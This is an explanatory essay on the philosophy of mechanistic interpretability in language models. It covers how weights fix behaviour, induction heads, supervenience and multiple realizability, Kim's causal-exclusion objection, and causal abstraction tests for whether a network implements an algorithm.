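# How the capabilities of language models depend on weights and computations: levels of explanation in interpretability

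## How weights and inputs fix what a model does

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it transforms an input. Training sets them, and a large model has many billions. Anyone who has the weights can compute what the model will do with a given input, but a list of the weights does not explain why the model can translate French or solve an equation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that searches trained networks for the mechanisms behind such abilities. It describes them in terms of "features" and "circuits", which are neither single weights nor outward behaviour. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether features and circuits are real properties of the network at a higher level than its numbers, or a convenience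 for people who cannot follow the numbers. This disagreement is hard to state, let alone settle, without an account of how weights, features, circuits and behaviour depend on one another.

### From text to probabilities

Most language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about its position. From then on every position in the text has a running vector, known as the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as follows,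 leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into scores that sum to 1, and adds up the values in proportion to the scores. A head "attends to" a token when that token's score is high. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

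After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To produce text, a program chooses a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

All the matrices in this account consist of weights, which stay constant after training. The queries, keys, values, scores, running vectors and logits are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Many authors call the attention scores "attention weights", but by this distinction they are activations. The difference matters for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. The examples do not change its weights, so whatever changes must be in the activations.

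### Features, circuits and the induction head

People use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as being in French, and for the pattern of activations that encodes the property. The text has the property whether or not any network encodes it. Writers who use "feature" for the pattern also disagree about which patterns count. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require the pattern to predict the presence of some concept and to causally affect the model's behaviour. They caution that a pattern that meets both conditions may be only one of several that encode the same concept.

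A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are either components, such as attention heads, or features in the activation sense, and its edges are the paths along which information passes between them.

The best-known example of a circuit contains the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text contains token A at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20. The circuit makes the model more likely to predict B next, in two steps.

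1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at position 6 attends to position 5 and writes into the vector at position 6 the information that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head working at position 20 forms a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by A. Position 6 has such a key. The head attends to it, copies the information that the token there is B, and so raises B's logit.

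*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are necessary because the vectors for B and for the second A initially share no information. In the example, "the preceding token is A" is a feature of the input at position 6, and what the previous-token head writes there is the feature in the activation sense. The circuit consists of the two heads and the path between them.

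The rule holds for any tokens A and B, so the circuit is not a table of memorized pairs. Olsson and colleagues also define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. The definition doesn't specify particular weights, so any weights that produce this behaviour satisfy it.

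It is harder to determine which capability the circuit explains. A capability is what a model tends to do across a range of inputs, as distinct from a single output. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, with causal evidence for small models and correlational evidence for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the proposal on 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task illustrated by the examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads but not the leading function-vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it severely.

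Olsson and colleagues, however, had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models. It seems that "in-context learning" had referred to two capabilities, and that researchers must specify the range of inputs and the measure of success before they can say what a capability depends on.

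### Dependence in one direction

The dependence of a model's behaviour on its weights is an example of what philosophers call supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure. People who say that A supervenes on B usually mean that B does not also supervene on A, although the definition allows both.

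A network with two hidden units is enough to show the one-way case. Let ReLU(z) be the larger of z and 0, and let the network compute

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The left unit has incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 2 and bias 0, where a bias is a constant added to the unit's input and counted among the weights. The right unit has incoming weight 1, outgoing weight −1 and bias −1. For the input 3, the activations are 3 and 2, and the output is 2·3 − 2 = 4.

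Swapping the two units reorders the weights, and the activations become 2 and 3, but the output is still 4 because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Rescaling a unit can also leave the function unchanged. If we double the right unit's incoming weight and bias to 2 and −2 and halve its outgoing weight to −½, its activation for the input 3 rises from 2 to 4, but its contribution remains −½·4 = −2. The same holds for every x, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Any positive factor would work in place of 2, so infinitely many settings of the weights give this one function. The function, however, cannot change unless the weights or the architecture change. It therefore supervenes on the architecture and weights together, but the weights do not supervene on it.

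Each of these settings realizes the function f, meaning that it makes the network compute f. Multiple realizability is the possibility that different lower-level states realize the same higher-level property. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) illustrates this with memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Polger defines it as requiring realizers that are "relevantly different", and the swapped network is a weak example by that standard because it has the same two units in another order. The example shows only that the dependence is one-way.

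The qualification has also caused problems in biology. Polger describes ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see to some extent, so the auditory cortex seemed to be a new realizer of vision. Critics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Experiments on different circuits for the same task are needed to determine whether trained networks offer better cases.

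A claim of supervenience records a pattern but does not explain why it holds. For example, the area of a circle supervenes on its radius and the radius on the area, but they cannot each explain the other. In a neural network, the pattern holds because the network computes its output from the weights and the input by the steps given above. This dependence is not mysterious in the way that the dependence of mind on brain can seem to be. It remains open whether knowing how the weights and input determine the output amounts to understanding the behaviour.

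### Probabilities, texts and success

The claim that the weights determine what a model does is too loose as it stands, because "what a model does" covers several things.

| What depends | What fixes it |
|---|---|
| Activations and next-token probabilities | Architecture, weights and input, given exact arithmetic |
| The text that comes out | All of these, plus the decoding rule, the random seed and the numerical details of hardware and software |
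| Success at a task | All of these, plus the prompt someone chooses to pose the task, the tools available and the facts that make an answer right |

The decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose a token. It usually draws one at random, with the seed determining the draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

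In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which Horace He and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They obtained 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

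The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is, affects the order of additions. A tiny discrepancy can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. When the team substituted routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

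The repair slows the model down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for LMSYS's version. That version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes random draws repeatable too.

The Feynman result, in which the same weights and input gave different outputs, is consistent with supervenience because the runs differed at a lower level, in the order of the additions. The base on which the text supervenes therefore includes the arithmetic the machine actually performs, as well as the weights and prompt.

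Whether a model succeeds at a task can also depend on facts outside the model. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill, where the arrangement of the ink fixes the shapes on the bill, but whether it is a dollar also depends on who printed it. Similarly, a model's answer to a question about today's prices may be right one year and wrong the next, even if its weights haven't changed.

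Performance on a test is therefore an uncertain guide to capability. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) applies the older distinction between performance and competence to both successes and failures. A model may succeed because the test items were in its training data. The second part of their *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that, on programming-contest problems absent from its training data, GPT-4 did much worse than its reported results. A model may also fail at something it has the means to do. The 2026 survey describes evidence of a general circuit for syllogisms, which other parts of the model can override when the conclusion conflicts with stored knowledge about the world.

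Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. They seem right that tests can't confirm a lack, since an untried prompt might have worked. But passing a test confirms a capability only if "capability" means no more than reliable success on inputs very like those in the test.

### The redescription fallacy

Even if arithmetic on weights and inputs fixes everything a model computes, it does not follow that the model does only arithmetic. Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract terms, such as statistical calculation or linear algebra. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and that a brain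 cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

In the 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner criticize a narrower fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because training minimizes errors in next-token prediction. They find two mistakes in this inference. It leaves out the later stages of training, which optimize models for other things, such as helpful answers. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more important because it applies even to a model that has had no later training. Natural selection similarly favours traits that aid reproduction, but it does not follow that animals only reproduce.

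The diagnosis shows why a low-level description may not be enough to conclude that a model lacks a capability, but it gives no reason to think the model has that capability. Not every argument of this form is fallacious. Millière and Buckner allow that a low-level description can rule out a capability if there is evidence that no system fitting that description could have it, and they mention results in complexity theory that set provable limits on what transformers can compute. They conclude that researchers often have to study the trained model itself to learn about capabilities within those limits.

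In the second part of the 2024 work, and again in a chapter, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, they make the stronger claim that a complete mathematical description of a language model, written as one enormous function composed of simpler ones, would on its own be "useless" for genuinely explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular case. The kind of explanation they favour identifies the parts of a mechanism, what the parts do and how their organization produces the behaviour, and so shows where an intervention would change the outcome.

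The two-unit network is a problem for this claim if the claim is meant to cover networks of every size. Its complete mathematical description is a single line, from which a reader can see that f is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 2 until x = 1, and rises with slope 1 after that. Given this description, f(3) = 4 seems to need no further explanation. The enormous function also contains information about interventions, since anyone who has it can change an activation and compute the consequences. But it does not show which of its billions of numbers matter when the model continues A with B, and which could be changed without effect. Perhaps this is only a limitation of human readers, and a reader with enough patience and memory would not have it. Or perhaps a good explanation has to leave out such detail, whoever reads it. The words "on its own" are compatible with both views, and the dispute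 over reduction is largely about which is correct.

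## Philosophical arguments about reducing a model's behaviour to its parts

A reductive explanation derives the behaviour of a whole from its parts and their arrangement, so higher-level terms such as "induction head" add nothing to the explanation. Defenders of nonreductive explanation hold that an explanation in higher-level terms can be good in its own right, even though lower-level facts determine everything it mentions. Both sides can accept supervenience and agree that features and circuits exist. Some of their disagreement arises because the word "level" has two senses.

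### Two senses of "level"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for describing the same information-processing machine. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that computation is appropriate for the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the machine uses. The implementation level covers the physical realization, which for a neural network means matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them.

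Levels of mechanism, by contrast, relate wholes to their parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron. Its firing is a simple activity within a larger mechanism, but a smaller mechanism, in which ion channels open and close, explains how it fires.

The two senses are independent of each other, since Marr's questions apply both to a whole mechanism and to each of its parts, as in the induction circuit.

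| Marr's level | The whole circuit | Its previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a sequence that has occurred before | Mark each position with the token before it |
| Algorithm | Find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it | Attend one position back and copy that token's identity |
| Implementation | The weight matrices of both heads | The weight matrices of this head |

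The entries in a column describe the same thing in different ways, while the middle and right-hand columns describe different things. The usual explanation of the circuit divides it into two heads and describes what each one does, without mentioning any weights. It explains the whole by its parts but does not replace the algorithm with matrix multiplication.

Millière and Buckner hold that mechanistic interpretability targets the algorithmic level, where an explanation gives the sequence of operations and leaves out engineering details. They also want an explanation to identify the parts of a mechanism, so their view involves levels of mechanism too.

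### Multiple realizability

In the 1960s and 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known argument for nonreductive explanation. They directed it against the view that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state.

1. Some higher-level properties have realizers with nothing relevant in common at the lower level. Fodor's example was money, which can be metal, paper or a signature on a cheque.
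2. Useful generalizations, such as those of economics, hold for all the realizers.
3. The only lower-level property that the realizers share is a long disjunction (metal of this shape, or paper with this ink, and so on), and no lower-level science has any use for it.
4. A lower-level theory therefore can't state the generalizations, and explanations that rely on them have no lower-level replacement.

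Putnam also argued that a higher-level explanation can be better even for a single case. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a one-inch round hole. One could in principle derive this from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. The shapes and the rigidity of the materials explain it better, because the derivation includes many facts that make no difference to whether the peg fits.

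Both arguments can be tried on a feature that researchers have studied closely. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It isn't a language model, but it has the same architecture. As Millière and Buckner recount, Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that its activations encode whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's disc. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. In a simplified version, let h be the activation vector and w the probe's constants for one square. The value of the feature is then

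F = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Many activation vectors give the same value of F. For example, if n = 2 and w = (1, 2), the vectors (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all give F = 4. So F is multiply realizable in a thin sense. But the property these vectors share, a weighted sum of 4, is easy to state in terms of activations. There is no unruly disjunction, so step 3 fails, and within this one network the feature in the activation sense reduces to a property of the activations.

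The argument is stronger when the claim is about many networks. Networks trained from different starting weights may need different values of w, and some may encode the square in a way that no weighted sum captures. They would still share an internal state that carries information about the square and influences the predicted moves, but describing them this way is already a higher-level description. Putnam's point about the peg applies even to one network. Explaining a predicted move by the value of F leaves out the rest of h, which improves the explanation if the rest of h makes no difference to the move, and experiments can test whether it does.

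Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have also concluded from multiple realizability that one can study the higher level and ignore the implementation. McGrath and Russin (2024) reject this conclusion in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. They distinguish ontological autonomy (higher-level kinds are not identical to lower-level kinds) from methodological autonomy (researchers can and must study the higher level independently). They think multiple realizability supports only ontological autonomy.

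Their example is chess. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical property makes something a pawn. A student of strategy can ignore the material because the rules are already known. Someone working out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move the same way. Cognitive scientists are in that observer's position, as are researchers who study trained networks.

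McGrath and Russin argue that both sides of an older debate wrongly assume that if a mental state is multiply realized, its implementation is irrelevant. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement symbolic programs, in which case psychologists could learn nothing from them. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience, and concluded that mental states are not multiply realized.

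Othello-GPT supports McGrath and Russin on this point. Li and colleagues looked for an encoding of black and white discs and needed nonlinear probes to find one. Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler code that represents discs relative to the player about to move. Someone who knew only the game would probably have described the board in black and white, and researchers had to study the activations to correct that higher-level description. The case for ontological autonomy is less secure because it depends on the premise that the realizers form a wildly disjunctive class, which may not hold for a single feature in a single network.

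### Kim's objection and the interventionist reply

Jaegwon Kim objected that nonreductive views leave higher-level properties with no causal role. Suppose that a higher-level property F is distinct from the activations that realize it. Those activations, together with the weights and the other activations in the same layer, are enough to produce the next layer, and so on up to the output. If the output already has a complete lower-level cause, F is either a redundant cause or not a cause. Kim found such widespread redundancy unbelievable, so he concluded that a higher-level property must either be identical to something at the lower level or cause nothing.

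Kim's premise that lower-level causes are complete is a substantial assumption about physics when applied to the mind, but it is unusually secure for a neural network, where it follows from how the program runs. His conclusion still does little to undermine F as a cause. F is a weighted sum of activations, so it is not a rival cause to them, and its effects are part of theirs. The objection threatens only the stronger view that features are something beyond the activations.

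Another reply draws on James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. In the version that Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables stay fixed. Nanda and colleagues intervened in this way by pushing the activations for an empty square in the direction that encodes "occupied by the player about to move", and the predicted moves changed accordingly. By Woodward's standard, this is evidence that the feature is a cause, regardless of what is also true of the individual activations.

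A follower of Kim can object that "all other variables" includes the activations, and that nobody can change F while they stay fixed, because F is a function of them. Woodward answers that variables tied to X by definition or supervenience need not be held fixed. Changing F while holding every activation fixed is a contradiction, so our inability to do it is no evidence that F causes nothing.

This reply seems right, provided that different ways of producing the same change in the higher-level variable have the same effect. The two-unit network from the previous section shows why this condition is needed. Let S be the sum of its activations, which for the input 3 is 3 + 2 = 5. If we raise S to 6 by adding 1 to the left unit, the output rises from 4 to 2·4 − 2 = 6. If we add 1 to the right unit instead, the output falls to 2·3 − 3 = 3. Raising S to 6 therefore has no single effect, even though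 S supervenes on the activations just as F does. Supervenience is not enough to make something a useful causal variable, and the theory of causal abstraction offers formal tests for what else is needed.

Woodward's account is a good defence of the claim that a higher-level variable can be a cause. It doesn't show that the variable is irreducible, because a weighted sum of activations can also pass its test for causation.

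### The search for one true decomposition

If some higher-level variables are better than others, one set may be the correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this view. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are falsifiable, concern the model itself, trace causes step by step, and are "ontic", meaning they refer only to real entities. For example, the explanation that a pen falls because the aether pushes it traces causes but is not ontic, because the aether does not exist.

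On one view, a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, called the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is then faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own at each layer. Matching the outputs is not enough, because two different algorithms can give the same outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for realism adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They argue that networks could predict new data as well as they do only by a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to structure in the world. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations under intervention, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.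 They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

An explanation's success is evidence that it is approximately right, but not that it is unique, since a coarse explanation and a fine one might both succeed. Matching the activations cannot decide between them either. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input matches perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi find such a record neither concise nor illuminating. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it, including how much precision that person needs. They seem to think there is one thing to be explained, but no single best description of it.

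Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a model has a single true decomposition. They see this assumption in how researchers write about "ground truth" features and react to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list of candidates. Depending on the experimenter's settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Researchers tend to regard this splitting as a defect, which it is only if there is one correct list of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the true division of living things. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best decomposition to vary with the purpose.

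This pluralism is compatible with realism about features. Several decompositions can be correct at once, and some are bad. For example, the sum S is a bad one for anyone who wants to control the output of the two-unit network.

The dispute is partly empirical. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's neurons are its natural units, and that researchers were wrong to think most neurons responded to unrelated things. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found that only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons were interpretable, by the project's most generous measure.

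Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If he is right, how finely neurons divide up concepts depends on the network and not on an experimenter's settings, which would strengthen the case for treating neurons as privileged units. But he notes that his percentages depend on what counts as a single thing. Even perfectly legible neurons would still be parts of circuits, which a researcher might have good reason to study.

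### The charge of reductionism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) criticize mechanistic interpretability as a reductionist attempt to explain complex systems from the bottom up. Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic approach does not have to treat lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real than higher-level ones. For example, a circuit of attention heads is as much a mechanism as the arithmetic inside one head.

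The reply addresses what is real, but the objection is also about research strategy. Even if every level is equally real, researchers could waste years by starting from the smallest parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are sympathetic to the field, recognize a similar risk. They accept that low-level explanations of a network may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, and compare this to the relation between particle physics and thermodynamics.

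A better answer to the worry about strategy is that the search for mechanisms doesn't have to start with a model's smallest parts. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) defend a coordinated strategy, in which researchers use a range of experimental methods, integrate the data, test hypotheses and refine theories. Williams and colleagues add that the search usually begins with a careful description of the behaviour to be explained. Errors in unusual cases, for instance, can indicate which algorithms are plausible before anyone examines the model's activations. The objection doesn't apply to interpretability research done this way, though it may apply to research that catalogues components in the hope that an explanation will emerge.

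Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards safety research likely to have an impact within 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The change is evidence of which research the team expects to be useful soon, not that a complete reduction is impossible.

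### Vehicle and content

So far F has been a quantity computed from activations. In that sense it is a realized property, because the activations determine its value. But researchers usually also claim that F represents something, for example that a square is occupied. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the "vehicle", and what it represents the "content". These terms match the two uses of "feature" described earlier.

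Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations h represents a property Z, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase as follows.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about Z. Formally, the mutual information I(h; Z) is high enough that a probe can predict Z from h.
- **Use.** The model uses this information, so removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on Z.
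- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about Z. If we patch the relevant information from an input that has Z into the activations for an input that lacks it, the model becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one that has Z.

A system can carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. There is stronger evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. Probes can decode the state of the board from its activations, and after the intervention described above, the model predicts moves as if an empty square were occupied.

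The criteria are also useful for criticizing experiments. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear probe for some property, such as whether a noun is plural, and remove the component of the activations that the probe relies on. They repeat this on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then performs worse, they infer that it was using the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that this method can't distinguish the property from a confounding one. If plural nouns tend to occur with some other property, the procedure may remove information about both.

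Better experiments can separate properties that usually occur together, but not properties that always do. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, and in a legal game the moves determine the state of the board. "This square holds a disc of the player about to move" is therefore true of exactly the same inputs as "this list of moves belongs to class C", where C contains all the lists that lead to such a board. The mutual information is the same for both properties, and every intervention has the same result, so we cannot use Harding's criteria to determine whether F is about a board or only about lists of moves.

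Williams and colleagues mention several factors that might determine what a vehicle represents, if anything does: its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. Some theories appeal instead to a correspondence between the structure of a model's internal states and the structure of a domain.

Whether content supervenes on the weights and activations depends on which theory is right. Suppose a puzzle has nothing to do with Othello, but its records look exactly like records of Othello games. Suppose also that training on these records produces a network with the same weights as Othello-GPT, and so the same activations and outputs for every input. If content depends on training history, F is about a board in one network and about the puzzle in the other, much as two identical pieces of paper can differ in whether they are dollars. If content depends on structure alone,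 F has the same content in both networks, but then it is hard to say why it should be about the board rather than the puzzle.

Kim's objection is a bigger problem for content than it was for F. On the historical theory, the two networks differ in content but behave identically, so the difference in content doesn't affect any output. Only the vehicles cause the outputs. Content could still help to explain why training favoured these weights and why the predicted moves are legal in an actual game of Othello, since both questions concern how the network relates to things outside it. An explanation of the network's output probabilities might therefore reduce to its parts even if an explanation of its success does not.

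## Formal tests of whether a network carries out an algorithm

The sum S in the two-unit network was a poor causal variable because different ways of raising it to 6 had different effects. The theory of causal abstraction provides a general test for this problem. A simple causal model, such as an algorithm, is an abstraction of a more detailed one, such as a network, only if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define what it means for a network to carry out, or implement, an algorithm.

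### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The example that Geiger and colleagues use comes from a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within one pair, same or different, also holds within the other. Two circles and two stars match, because the objects in each pair are the same. An algorithm for the task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

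B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

C = 1 means that the relations match. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so B₁ and B₂ are 0 and C is 1.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, usually with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1 in this example, C changes to 0. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but fixes some variable at the value it has for another input, the source. Language model researchers often call this activation patching.

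A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the weights determine the mechanisms.

### The condition for abstraction

Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). H is an abstraction of L if the following holds for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

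- L_i is the network after intervention i.
- Run gives the values of all of a model's variables once it has run.
- τ translates the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the counterpart of i.

The condition requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Two interventions on the network that translate to the same intervention on the algorithm must therefore give the same translated result. S fails this test, so no algorithm in which S determines the output can satisfy the condition.

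As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the condition does not specify where in the network each high-level variable is. Geiger and colleagues therefore add a requirement and call the result constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable must have its own group of network variables, the groups must not overlap, and τ must compute each high-level variable's value from its group alone. Some network variables may belong to no group.

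### The "same or different" network

Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that meets these requirements. It has four inputs, two hidden layers and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The inputs correspond to A₁ to A₄. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄. C is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive. The variables k₁ to k₄ don't belong to any group.

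For the base input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), the second is (0, 0, 1, 1), and y = ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means the relations match. The source input (1, 0, 1, 1) has an equal second pair, so its h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Putting these values into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second to (1, 0, 1, 0). The output becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means the relations do not match. The algorithm gives the same answer when B₁ is 0 and we set B₂ to 1. The network and the algorithm agree in this way for every base and source with 0/1 inputs.

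The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) for h₃ and h₄ both realize B₂ = 0. Swapping them never changes the output, because the next layer uses only the sum h₃ + h₄. So B₂, unlike S, has the same effect however the network realizes it.

This holds only for values that some input produces. If we set h₃ and h₄ to 5 in the base run, they are equal, so B₂ should be 1 and the relations should not match. But k₂ becomes 9, k₃ is 1 and k₄ is 10, so y = ReLU(9 − 0.99 − 9.9) = 0, which indicates a match. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting constructive abstraction to values that inputs produce. The claim that the network implements the algorithm therefore applies only to its normal range of operation.

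### Permitted re-descriptions

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, since they tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other things. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a minimal example, a model that computes whether two bits are both 1. Its two hidden units have the values

u₁ ≈ 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

u₂ ≈ −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The two units together encode both bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20°, so neither unit corresponds to either bit. Undoing the rotation gives one coordinate for each bit.

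Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers first re-describe the network's variables by any one-to-one function from a permitted class. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under some permitted re-description. In earlier work on a network trained on the "same or different" task, Geiger and others found no grouping of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that interchange interventions on the network have the effects they would have in the algorithm.

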